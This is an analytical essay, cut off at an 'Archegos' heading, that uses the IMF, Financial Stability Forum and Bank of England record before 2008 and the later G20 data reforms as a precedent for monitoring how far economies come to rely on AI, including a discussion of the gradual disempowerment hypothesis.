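# Financial surveillance before and after 2008 as a precedent for monitoring reliance on AI

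## Systemic risk, the bodies that watched for it, and slow reliance on AI

Financial surveillance is the regular official monitoring of economies and financial systems to detect and report dangers. Before 2008, governments gave this work to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a forum of officials in Basel and their own central banks, which largely failed to warn of the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Governments have since rebuilt much of this monitoring system. Some researchers now worry about another slow danger, that economies and states are coming to depend on artificial intelligence (AI) without anyone having checked how deeply, and they look to finance for a precedent.

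### Sound banks, unsound system

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, rather than one firm in it. Official definitions usually add a consequence. *Systemically Important Banks* quotes the definition that the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank in Basel) and the Financial Stability Board agreed on in 2009, under which a disruption to financial services is systemic only if it could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A bank failure in which only the shareholders lose money does not qualify.

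A financial system can fail even when every bank in it behaves carefully. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an asset sale. When an asset becomes riskier, a prudent bank sells some of it. If many banks hold the same asset and all of them sell, the price collapses, which forces them to take further steps.

Suppose a bank holds 100 of the asset, owes 95 and has 5 of capital, and wants its assets to be no more than twenty times its capital. If the price drops by 1%, the bank has 99 and still owes 95, so its capital is 4. To get back to twenty times capital, it must sell 19 and shrink to 80. One bank can do this without disturbing the market. If the whole industry does it and pushes the price down by another 1%, each bank's capital falls to 3.2 and each has to sell a further 15.2. None of the banks has acted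 foolishly, and a supervisor inspecting any one of them would probably have approved of the sale.

Microprudential oversight aims to keep each financial institution sound, while macroprudential oversight aims to keep the whole system sound, including against dangers that no single firm's accounts show. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A macroprudential supervisor cares how the portfolio performs, while a microprudential one gives equal and separate weight to each security. Crockett disagreed with the microprudential maxim that the system is stable so long as every institution is sound. He thought it was too strict, because the occasional failure of a bank is not the problem and preventing every failure weakens market discipline. He also thought it was insufficient, because it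 ignores how banks affect each other when they all act alike. Even the usual supervisory practice of comparing a bank with its peers can mislead, since it assumes that the average bank is in good shape.

One of the two dimensions of systemic risk is its build-up over time. During a boom, credit and asset prices drive each other up, and debt accumulates while conditions look benign. Crockett advised thinking of risk as growing in the upswing and only materialising in the recession, the reverse of the received view. He explained that this is hard to act on because the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak, when the danger is greatest. They are low because asset prices are high, lenders charge little extra for risky loans and banks set little aside for losses. He therefore recommended that banks build up defences in good years and draw on them in bad ones.

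The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is distributed across firms at one moment. Many firms can fail together if they have a common exposure, meaning they depend on the same asset, supplier or model. One firm's losses can also reach others through the links between them. Crockett accepted that crises can spread from one failing firm to the next, as people often picture them, but thought that costly crises more often come from groups of institutions with the same exposure. The remedy for this dimension is that supervisors should hold a firm to a tighter standard if its failure would do more damage to the rest.

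### The origin of the word

Clement (2010), in *The term "macroprudential"*, used the BIS archives to trace the word to a meeting of the Cooke Committee on 28 and 29 June 1979. The committee, a group of bank supervisors that later became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, was discussing what data to collect on international lending, which was growing quickly, especially to developing countries. Its chairman, W. P. Cooke of the Bank of England, said that macroprudential problems were a justifiable concern of the committee, but only up to the point where they merged into macroeconomic ones. In a report that November, the committee explained the idea more usefully, saying that banks could come under strain together in a way that studying one bank's balance sheet would not necessarily reveal.

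In February 1980, a working party under Alexandre Lamfalussy, economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements, used the word "macroprudential" seven times in a 14-page report to the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries. The governors' public statement in April did not include the word. An early draft had said that supervisors needed to take the macroprudential view into account, but the drafters cut the line because some of them felt it might suggest that supervisors had been doing inadequate work.

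The word "macroprudential" first appeared in a public document in 1986, in a report on derivatives and other financial innovations, and was then rarely used until the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Crockett, who ran the BIS, defined it precisely in a speech to an international conference of bank supervisors in September 2000. *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability: six years on*, a speech to the same conference by his successor, Knight (2006), said that the macroprudential view had gained support but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles. Clement's count of internet references, though a crude measure, suggests that it had gained little support outside the BIS. The count was around 5,000 for the years from 2000 to 2007, and 123,000 for the two years or so after January 2008.

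### The watchers before 2008

The IMF had the widest remit. Its main tool for single countries was the Article IV consultation, a review of a member's economy and policies, usually held once a year. From 1999 it also ran the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) with the World Bank, an in-depth review of a country's financial system. It published two flagship global reports, each twice a year: the *World Economic Outlook* on growth, trade and prices, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* on markets and banks.

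The FSAP was the tool best suited to finding weaknesses inside a banking system, but countries could opt out of it. *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?* (Helleiner, 2010) describes how developing countries, wary of standards that rich countries had written, insisted that the reviews be voluntary and that governments be able to block publication. The United States then declined to take part. By September 2008, 126 countries had completed an FSAP or were undergoing one, but China and the United States, where the crisis began, were not among them.

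The G7 countries created the Financial Stability Forum (FSF) in early 1999 to look for weaknesses in the world financial system, with Crockett as its first chairman. It brought together the finance ministry, central bank and supervisor of each G7 country, the main international organisations and the bodies that write financial standards. In principle it was the one body that could have combined their information, but it had a very small secretariat in Basel and placed no obligations on its members. Within its first year it set up working groups on hedge funds and other highly indebted institutions, short-term capital flows and offshore centres. After that, Helleiner writes, it took a more low-key role, publishing regular evaluations of risks to the system and status reports on others' work. In April 2009 the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board, which has more members and a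 wider mandate.

Many central banks also published a financial stability report once or twice a year, as the Bank of England did from 1996. These reports surveyed the debts of households and firms, the condition of the banks and the risks in markets. Governments and banks were free to ignore the advice in any of these publications.

Judging such work by whether it predicted the date of a crash would be unfair. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which examined the IMF's record from 2004 to 2007, conceded at the outset that the IMF had not foreseen the crisis, its timing or its size. The office asked whether the IMF had identified the vulnerabilities that made the system fragile, and what it had told its members about them. In 2000, Crockett had likewise called the trigger of a reversal "essentially unpredictable" and argued for measuring the weaknesses that build up beforehand.

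The crisis began in early 2007 in the American market for subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a preceding boom in which asset prices rose, measured risk fell, and the share prices of banks that held back suffered. Banks grew by borrowing more, much of it short-term. When mortgage losses left lenders unsure which banks were sound, they refused to renew these loans. Banks had to sell assets into a falling market, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, lost its funding in 2007; Brunnermeier and colleagues think it might well have survived with the same assets if its own borrowing had been longer-term. In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, credit markets froze around the world, governments rescued banks with public money, and a deep recession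 followed. Closely regulated banks in closely regulated countries were at the centre of the crisis, so a simple lack of supervision cannot explain it.

### Adoption, reliance and gradual disempowerment

Statistics on AI mostly measure adoption, or use, rather than reliance. Reliance is the degree to which an activity would suffer if the AI systems it uses failed or erred, or if their supplier withdrew them. Suppose two tax offices use the same model to check the same share of returns. One keeps inspectors who still check a sample by hand and could take over the rest within weeks. The other let its inspectors go three years ago and has trained nobody since. An adoption survey would show no difference between the offices, but they differ in fallback capacity, the share of an AI-supported activity that people or other systems could still carry out without the AI.

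*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that replace staff with AI produce visible output but have a hidden dependence on human review, training and institutional competence. It argues that firms let these decay because cutting them brings immediate gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that more automation need not make an economy less stable, provided the fallbacks are reliable. It argues that AI matters for the whole system once it creates dependencies through which errors reach many organisations. Both works offer reasoning rather than measurements, but they agree on what would need to be measured.

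Reliance on AI can grow along both dimensions that apply to finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the cross-sectional one in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If hundreds of applications use a single model, a bias in its outputs appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Models from different suppliers can also fail together if they have similar training data. They therefore criticize the European Union's AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from the amount of computation used to train a model. A small system in critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that few institutions depend on.

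The most far-reaching claim about build-up over time comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, with no single moment of crisis. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people in part because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that ruined its members would have died out with them.
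2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at one task after another, and competition pushes each firm and ministry to make the switch, whatever its managers think of the general direction.
3. As human work loses its value, people lose the leverage that came with it. Voting and consumer choice continue, but they steer less of what happens.
4. Losses in one domain deepen losses in the others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes how much people are willing to hand over.
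5. Past some point people can no longer get their influence back, although nobody ever seized it from them.

None of this requires a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI that seeks power. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the danger remains even if every AI does exactly what it is told.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the argument fails at this point. If AI systems do what their owners want, they still serve humans. Wages may vanish, but the income would then go to people who own capital, which capable AI can invest for them. The heads of the leading states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. On this view the likely result is an extreme concentration of power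 among a few people, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose out despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what people intend) are about a tenth as likely as such a concentration, or as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. His objection deserves serious consideration, but he presents his notes as very rough, so the number deserves little weight.

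The answer to it has to be that people can own something without controlling it. An owner may hold a fortune and decide very little if they depend on AI to manage the assets and report on how things are going, and on a state run largely by AI to enforce their ownership. The disagreement depends mainly on how likely this is, and nobody has evidence that settles it. This question matters less for monitoring, because most people lose influence in Davidson's version too, and the early signs would look much the same.

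In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He finds that the feedback in them only ever makes things worse, and that they leave out the conflict, organised resistance and reversals that have accompanied earlier major technologies. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. But people resist only what they have noticed, and a slow loss of fallback capacity is easy to miss.

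### Why people look to finance

Davidson also argues that there is less need to work now on a gradual danger, because people can understand it as it unfolds and respond better than they could today. Finance before 2008 is a discouraging test of that idea. The danger built up over years, while several well-staffed institutions had the job of looking for it.

Besides developing slowly, growing reliance on AI would resemble a credit boom in looking like success. During a credit boom, profits and house prices rise and defaults fall. As reliance on AI grows, costs fall and output rises while the people who could do the work by hand retire or forget how. Neither danger shows in any one firm's books. A company can report truthfully that it has moved its customer service to a good AI supplier, as a bank could report truthfully that it held highly rated mortgage securities, but neither report would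 show how many other firms had done the same.

Financial surveillance is an imperfect precedent for monitoring reliance on AI. Hacker and colleagues point out that finance is complex but works within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, while AI systems are more opaque and feed back on their surroundings in less predictable ways. Kasirzadeh has proposed a scenario, which Jedlička summarises, in which moderate harms from AI wear down a society's resilience until it collapses. That resembles a financial crisis closely enough for the methods used in finance to be worth trying. But gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, need not include a collapse. The bodies that monitored finance could check their indicators against a long list of past crashes, but no such list exists for a loss of influence that never produces a crash.

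## What the IMF, the Financial Stability Forum and central banks said from 2004 to 2007

From 2004 to 2007, the IMF, the Financial Stability Forum and central banks identified many of the weaknesses that led to the 2008 financial crisis, but mostly in reports whose main conclusions were reassuring. A body monitoring reliance on AI could likewise detect a danger and still leave its readers unworried.

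### The IMF's two flagship reports

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) is the fullest account of the IMF's record. The office did not expect the IMF to have predicted the crash, but it found that the IMF had given few clear warnings even of the underlying vulnerabilities.

Most of the warnings that did exist appeared in the *Global Financial Stability Report*. In various issues, the staff wrote that plentiful money was pushing asset prices too high, that new instruments were moving credit risk from banks to other investors, and that complex products bought with borrowed money might become hard to sell. The warnings were general and included no estimate of the possible losses.

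The *World Economic Outlook* was more optimistic, and senior officials based their speeches largely on it. In April 2004 it called the outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade, and in April 2006 it placed the world economy in the "midst of an extraordinary purple patch". In April 2007, when American mortgage lenders were already failing, it forecast continued strong growth and said that risks had declined since the previous September. In August 2007 the IMF's management still described the global outlook as "very favorable". The *Global Financial Stability Report* had become more cautious by then, but its April 2007 issue followed a warning about a possible "disorderly correction" in some markets with the assurance that the foundations of financial stability were "strong".

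Most of the national officials and IMF staff whom the evaluators interviewed had the impression that the IMF was warning only about trade imbalances and inflation. Some of them had a motive to say they hadn't been warned about other risks, so their memories are weak evidence by themselves, but the published quotations support their account.

Several people inside the IMF objected at the time. In spring 2005 a member of its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, told colleagues that the staff's favourable assessment merely described "the calm before the storm". That autumn one department wrote that the most damaging bubbles are those that last long enough for almost everyone to believe in a new paradigm. Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 *Global Financial Stability Report* before publication doubted its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient.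 But even in the board's confidential sessions on the world economy from 2004 to 2008, the staff flagged credit derivatives only once, by the evaluators' count, compared with fifteen times for rising oil prices.

The American mortgage market is the clearest example of a risk that the IMF named and then played down. In April 2006, shortly before house prices peaked, IMF staff noted the rising share of unusual mortgages, such as loans on which the borrower at first pays only interest. They concluded that a slower housing market would probably do limited damage to the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders were bundling mortgages into securities and selling them.

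Neither reason was good. Defaults are low while house prices rise, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house or take out a new loan against it. Crockett had described this problem in 2000. The sale of mortgages showed that the original lender had passed on the risk, but not who now held it or whether they could bear the losses. The danger was also public knowledge. The FBI had warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004, and by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were running front-page stories about a housing bubble.

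Little of what the IMF wrote about global risks reached its talks with individual governments. In an earlier evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that only 14% of the senior staff it surveyed reported discussing topics from the *World Economic Outlook* with national authorities. The United States had declined an assessment under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), and IMF staff relied largely on what American officials told them about the country's banks. In 2005 the staff called the US financial sector "resilient and well regulated". They first analysed subprime lending in July 2007, more than six months after problems had surfaced. In that year's review they also praised the United States for letting many firms operate "without the props and constraints of prudential norms".

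The IMF treated Britain much the same way. In February 2006, in a follow-up to its FSAP, it noted that British banks were relying more on wholesale funding (money borrowed in financial markets rather than from depositors) and making more subprime loans. It then described the banking system as one of the strongest in the advanced economies.

The IMF held up the United States and Britain as models for other countries. It told Germany that its banks' profits were below international levels and that innovation needed to advance further, and it told Canada that its cautious banks earned much less on their assets than American ones. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, some of the "impediments" that the IMF wanted such countries to remove helped to protect them later. A senior IMF official admitted to the evaluators that high bank profits in the United States and Britain had been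 a warning sign that the IMF missed.

### The dollar crisis that did not happen

The IMF did warn forcefully that the large US external deficit could lead to a global recession. Foreigners were financing the deficit by buying American assets, and the IMF feared that they would suddenly withdraw their money, causing the dollar to plunge and interest rates to jump. In 2006 and 2007 it brought together China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States to agree on ways to reduce the imbalances. When the crisis came, investors instead fled into the dollar, and interest rates around the world fell to new lows.

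The worry had some basis, because foreign money helped to keep American interest rates low and push up the prices of houses and risky securities. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks the IMF was right to stress the imbalances but should have asked what the money was doing inside the financial system. A team of IMF experts came close to asking this in a background paper for the talks. They examined how a disorderly adjustment would affect finance in the United States and the euro area and sketched the outlines of a systemic crisis, but nobody followed it up. The IMF also proposed a second round of talks, on the financial sector, but too few of the countries concerned supported it.

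The IMF also had evidence that its main remedy was misdirected. It kept urging the American government to reduce its budget deficit, but an internal analysis in 2006 showed that the external deficit closely followed the balance between household saving and investment and had little correlation with the government's budget. The staff still gave household borrowing little attention in their advice.

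### Iceland

In 2003 the assets of Iceland's banks were about equal to the country's annual output, and they then grew to almost ten times annual output. At that size, a 5% loss on those assets would equal about half a year's output, which no government could easily cover.

In their 2007 Article IV consultation with Iceland, the IMF's staff noted the size of the country's banks but did not treat it as an urgent problem. They worried more that the economy might overheat. They called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought the banks well placed to withstand significant shocks. Earlier that year, an internal task force had cited the IMF's work on Iceland as a useful illustration of how to analyse the links between finance and the economy. A member of the Executive Board objected that Iceland was essentially operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets, and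 some investment banks had serious doubts about its three largest private banks. Neither the objection nor these doubts changed the IMF's approach. After the consultation, Iceland had no IMF mission chief, the official who leads the work on a country, for about six months.

In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland that contradicted each other. In an update of the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), its financial experts listed many vulnerabilities but wrote that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. They treated the banks' growing deposits from foreign savers as reducing risk, and mentioned only in passing that such deposits might be volatile. In the Article IV report, the economists covering the country warned that it could face "severe financial strain". Iceland's three largest banks failed that October.

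In Switzerland a year earlier, the disagreement had gone the other way. The financial experts had raised concerns about the high debts and foreign exposure of the two largest banks, while the country report had played down the risks to the system. The IMF therefore needed a way to notice such disagreements and settle them before publishing, because trusting one side over the other would not have been enough.

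### The Financial Stability Forum in Paris and Frankfurt

The Financial Stability Forum published little about its meetings beyond short press releases. *How Global Watchdogs Missed a World of Trouble* (Blustein 2012) uses confidential minutes and interviews with scores of officials to reconstruct what members said at them. Some of their remarks were far-sighted. In March 2002 Jürgen Stark of the German central bank asked whether the United States had a housing bubble. About a year later Alastair Clark of the Bank of England asked where the credit risk had gone, now that banks were selling it to investors who might understand it less well. In September 2005 the Forum's secretariat pointed out that large banks with similar risk models might all try to sell at the same time.

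After meeting in Paris in September 2006, the Financial Stability Forum (2006) said in a press release that the economic outlook was broadly supportive of financial stability and that financial firms had strong balance sheets. It then listed four concerns: household debt and housing markets, debt-financed company takeovers, the complexity of financial instruments, and global imbalances. It asked firms to take account of a possible reversal of the good conditions and to run stress tests in which several things went wrong together. This advice was sensible, but the Forum did not ask any supervisor to check whether firms had followed it, or to do anything about mortgage lending. The rest of the press release covered avian flu, offshore financial centres and accounting standards, among other things.

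The secretariat had used stronger words in private. Before the meeting, it wrote in a note to members, which Blustein quotes, that the good conditions "may be approaching a turning point" and that it saw clear signs of a significant cooling in American house prices. It added that stress tests suggested financial institutions could absorb losses on mortgages, but that changes in the market made past patterns an unreliable guide.

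The discussion was less alarming than the note. Susan Bies of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said that house prices were rising more slowly, not falling, and that many borrowers' payments would not go up for another couple of years. Nout Wellink, the head of the Dutch central bank, thought that excessive mortgage lending would hurt households but affect banks only through their reputations. Timothy Geithner of the New York Federal Reserve was more concerned and argued that stress testing was still not good enough. Ian Macfarlane, the outgoing head of Australia's central bank, said at the end that members had identified many areas of concern over the years, but that it was not always clear how useful these discussions had been.

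American foreclosures reached a record in the last quarter of 2006, and two dozen mortgage lenders went bankrupt or closed in the weeks before the Frankfurt meeting of 29 March 2007. The members first discussed whether this threatened the global financial system. According to the minutes, Randall Kroszner of the Federal Reserve told them that the affected loans, subprime mortgages with variable rates, made up only 7 to 8% of American mortgages, that investors could still trade the securities based on them, and that there was little sign of the problem spreading. The minutes record no disagreement, and a former member told Blustein that nobody at the table had questioned Kroszner's account.

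Kroszner's figure, the share of bad loans in all mortgages, was the wrong one for judging the danger because it did not show who would bear the losses or how much they had borrowed. Even a small loss can be serious for a bank with little capital, and if nobody knows which banks hold the bad loans, lenders may distrust all of them.

In the press release on its spring meeting, the Financial Stability Forum (2007) mentioned subprime mortgages once, as one of the worries behind recent market turbulence. It again asked firms to consider the possibility of a longer and deeper retreat from risk. It acknowledged that questions remained about how instruments for credit risk transfer, which pass the risk of default to other investors, would behave under stress. The Forum asked the Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, to consider how far it should update its 2005 paper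 on the subject. The Financial Stability Forum planned to keep monitoring debt-financed takeovers and to meet next in September.

The crisis broke out before then. When the Forum's members met in New York in late September 2007, they still agreed that the world economy was generally strong, that underlying credit problems were limited to a small proportion of credit instruments, and that regulated institutions had sound levels of capital. The Financial Stability Forum (2007) also set up a working group to study the causes of the turmoil, with a final report due in April 2008. That month the IMF estimated that financial-sector losses could reach a trillion dollars, and senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.

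### The Bank of England's six vulnerabilities

The Bank of England analysed the system in more detail than the Forum. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2006), published in July, set out six vulnerabilities:

- Investors were accepting unusually little compensation for taking risks, so prices could fall sharply if they changed their minds.
- There were large financial imbalances among the major economies.
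- Some companies were rapidly taking on more debt, partly to finance takeovers.
- British households had high debts relative to their incomes.
- A group of very large financial institutions was becoming more important to the whole system.
- Banks depended on shared systems for payments and trading, and some had not prepared well for a breakdown.

The Bank's staff estimated how much damage each of these could do. In an extreme scenario, some of them could cost the major British banks nearly a year's profits. Several together could cost more than a year's profits and reduce the banks' capital. The Bank thought such combinations very unlikely and concluded that the financial system had "continuing high resilience".

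By April 2007 the Bank of England thought several risks to the financial system had grown slightly. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2007) nevertheless began, "The UK financial system remains highly resilient". It cited as evidence that the major banks were very profitable, with a median return on equity of 22% in 2006, that they held more capital than the rules required, and that investors charged little to insure the banks' debts against default. All three measures look good in a boom, a problem the Bank partly recognised when it warned that large institutions' own measures of market risk might be low only because markets were calm.

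In the same report, the Bank's staff described fairly accurately what was about to happen. They warned that lenders who planned to sell their loans had less reason to check the borrowers, and that investors who bought the loans often knew little about them and relied on credit ratings. If buyers disappeared, banks could be left holding loans they had meant to sell. The staff had seen signs of all this in American subprime lending, but they treated subprime as a warning about what might happen in a more important market, such as corporate debt, rather than as a place where a serious crisis could start. Five months before Northern Rock lost its funding, they also noted that British banks relied more on wholesale funding than before, but thought the banks' dependence on the riskier short-term kind was more modest.

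The Bank had said that the events it described were unlikely, and one crisis does not prove that it had the odds wrong. Its estimates of the damage are harder to defend. It expected even a combination of shocks to cause only "some material erosion of capital", but in 2008 the British government had to rescue several of the country's largest banks. The Bank's list of sixteen large institutions whose distress could harm the system included one of these, the Royal Bank of Scotland, as well as Lehman Brothers. Even so, its priorities in April 2007 were better stress tests, more reliable payment and trading systems, and better preparation for a crisis, and did not include making banks hold more capital while they were so profitable.

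### The economists who warned

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements warned more persistently than those at any other official institution. According to Blustein, its chief economist, William White, warned repeatedly of a crash, and he and his deputy, Claudio Borio, were among the most prominent advocates of macroprudential policy. Borio also belonged to the working group that looked for vulnerabilities before each meeting of the Financial Stability Forum. Roger Ferguson, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, who led the Forum from 2003 to 2006, nicknamed White "Merry Sunshine". White and Borio argued that booms in credit and asset prices create the conditions for a bust. This reasoning makes White's record more meaningful than if he had merely been gloomy, since anyone who keeps predicting a crash will eventually be right.

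Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how financiers were paid. He spoke in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated the career of the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, accepted that modern finance had brought large benefits. But he pointed out that fund managers gained a lot from good results and lost much less from bad ones, and that their income depended on outperforming competitors. This gave them a reason to take tail risks (risks of a rare but severe loss), which are easy to hide from investors.

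Suppose a manager earns 2 a year for guaranteeing a debt of 100, and each year there is a 3% chance that the borrower defaults and the whole 100 is lost. On average the guarantee loses about 1 a year. But there is about an 86% chance that the borrower goes five years without defaulting, during which the manager appears to earn steady returns without risk.

Rajan added that managers have a reason to copy each other, because a manager who fails along with everyone else doesn't look especially bad. Low interest rates worsen both hidden risk-taking and copying, since managers must then take more risk to earn the returns they have promised. Together, these incentives can push many funds into the same hidden risk during a boom.

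In earlier crises, investors had moved their money into banks, which could then lend to firms that had lost other funding. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the full paper behind the speech, argued that banks might no longer be able to do this, because they now needed working markets to manage their own risks. Banks sold many of their ordinary loans, but they usually kept the part that took the first losses and used the freed capacity for more complicated business. He thought these changes might have made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though the probability was still small. His data supported a more modest claim, that banks were no safer than before despite having more capital.

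He also suggested that supervisors might need to look beyond banks to institutions such as hedge funds. Fund managers might have to invest perhaps a tenth of their pay in the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit, so that they would share in any losses that appeared later. He admitted that the size of the danger was uncertain, but did not think policymakers could keep citing uncertainty as a reason to do nothing when the possible damage was so large.

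Kohn (2005), a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued against Rajan at the conference in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He appealed to what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and technological change generally make people better off if the economy is stable. Rajan did not deny this, but he argued that private incentives can also reward people for taking risks whose costs fall on everyone else.

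Rajan presented the speech as his personal view, and the IMF posted it on its website. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that his analysis did not influence the IMF's work programme or its later flagship reports. Eight months after the speech, the IMF wrote that a slower American housing market would probably do little harm to the financial sector.

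## The data the watchers had and the data collected since

After the crisis, the IMF's evaluators and its staff disagreed about whether missing data explained the failure to warn of it. Governments largely acted as if missing data was the reason, and collected much more.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office called the lack of data a problem, but not a core reason for the IMF's performance. It found that staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, leverage (borrowing relative to capital), high-risk instruments and household debt. The IMF estimated the financial sector's losses in April 2008 with no more access to data than it had before. It had praised securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, for spreading risk despite having little data, and had raised the alarm about some emerging markets with even less. The office added that the teams covering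 rich countries usually got the information they asked for, and that it was unclear what they would have done with more.

In a reply printed with the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's report, IMF staff objected that they had lacked information on exposures banks kept off their balance sheets, shadow banking (bank-like lending by firms outside bank regulation), links between institutions, and individual banks' balance sheets. Such data could have shown whether securitisation was dispersing or concentrating risk. Supervisors had also resisted sharing what they knew about the largest international firms.

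Each explanation fits a different risk. The evaluators are right about the build-up of risk over time, because anyone could look up American household debt and house prices, or compare the size of Iceland's banks with its economy. But the distribution of risk across firms was largely hidden. When Randall Kroszner reassured the Financial Stability Forum about subprime mortgages in March 2007, the other members could not have learned from any international statistics which banks would bear the losses.

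The April 2008 estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks. The crisis had been under way for months by then, and falling prices had shown roughly how bad the loans were. The estimate was a total for the whole sector, so it did not show which banks were in danger. Still, the staff's defence does not excuse the reassuring tone of what they published, because if they didn't know where the risk had gone, they had no grounds for writing that it had been spread safely.

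In *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) accepted that poor statistics had not caused the crisis, but wrote that gaps in the data had left policymakers unprepared for events involving complex instruments, off-balance-sheet entities and cross-border links. Some useful data existed but arrived too late, and some officials did not know which series were available.

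### The Data Gaps Initiative

The G20 endorsed the 20 recommendations in that paper, which became the G20 Data Gaps Initiative. It is a programme for getting countries to produce the same statistics in the same form, rather than a single database. National statistical offices, central banks and supervisors compile the figures, and send many of them to the IMF or the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The main ones are:

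- Financial soundness indicators, which countries report to the IMF, describe the health of a country's banks, such as how much capital they hold.
- International banking statistics, which central banks report to the BIS, show how much the banks of one country have lent to another.
- The IMF's portfolio survey shows which countries' investors hold securities issued in which other countries.
- Sectoral accounts show what households, companies, governments and financial firms each own and owe.

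With these, an official can see that one country's banks have lent heavily to another country, or that its households are borrowing faster than their incomes grow. The figures are mostly national totals, so they do not show which bank made the loans. The IMF and FSB recognised this limit and asked for figures on the spread within each total, since a sound average can hide a few very weak banks. They also asked for a common template for reporting the exposures of the largest international institutions, and for more information on what they called "crowded trades", the common exposures that Kroszner's audience had most needed to know about.

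Progress has been slow. According to the IMF's overview of the programme, *G20 Data Gaps Initiative*, some economies still could not supply full data on international banking, securities lending and the foreign exposures of non-bank companies when the second phase ended in December 2021. According to the IMF's latest progress report, *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025), China had a preliminary framework for the consolidated banking statistics, which count a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries together with it, but its data were not yet good enough. South Africa had made no progress on these statistics.

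The third phase, due to finish in 2027, mostly covers newer subjects: climate change, the distribution of household income and wealth, and financial technology. Participation is voluntary. Twelve of the recommendations apply to 25 economies each, which makes 300 gaps to close. By August 2025 the participants had closed 38. The IMF recorded another 70 as not an immediate priority for the country concerned. Some statistical offices were still waiting for agreements to use data held by other agencies in their own country.

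### Identifiers and trade repositories

National totals cannot show that one client has borrowed from six banks. To see that, an authority needs records of individual contracts and a reliable way to identify the parties.

The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that serves this second purpose. A company registers its name, address and any parent company with an approved issuer, and the public can look up the entry. If several banks report contracts under the same code, an authority can add them up even if each bank spells the client's name differently.

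Trade repositories are central databases of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Before the crisis, often only the two parties to a privately negotiated derivative knew about it. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), by the European Securities and Markets Authority, explains how the European Union's system works. Firms based in the EU must report all their derivative trades to a repository, and only private individuals are exempt. Supervisors get a weekly snapshot of outstanding contracts and a separate record of every change to them. Firms also update each contract's value daily. In principle, supervisors can therefore see how much a client has bet on one share across all reporting banks, and whether the bet is growing.

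Each repository covers only the trades that its own jurisdiction's rules require firms to report, and officials cannot reliably combine records from different repositories without common identifiers. China, for example, has had a repository recognised by the FSB since 2021, but Chinese authorities issued standards for identifying transactions and products only in September 2024.

### The yearly count of non-bank finance

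Since the crisis, the FSB has also measured finance outside banks. Every year, national authorities send it figures on the assets of investment funds, hedge funds, finance companies and similar institutions. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90% of world output. According to the FSB (2025), non-banks' assets grew by 9.4% in 2024, twice as fast as banks' assets, to $256.8 trillion, or 51% of all financial assets.

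Most of that is not dangerous in the way a bank can be. The FSB also calculates a "narrow measure" of the activities most likely to have bank-like weaknesses, such as running a fund whose investors might all withdraw at once or lending that relies on short-term borrowing. This shows in which countries and kinds of firm these activities are growing. IMF staff said they had lacked that kind of information before 2008.

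But a yearly total shows little about who has lent to whom. In July 2025 the FSB (2025) reported that its members still had problems with the availability, quality, use and sharing of data on non-banks. It had set up a task force, which would start with traders who use borrowed money to bet on government bonds as a test case. One of the task force's aims was to explore "whether and how" authorities could share information to reduce significant threats (FSB 2025), a question still unsettled sixteen years after the first recommendations.

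### Archegos

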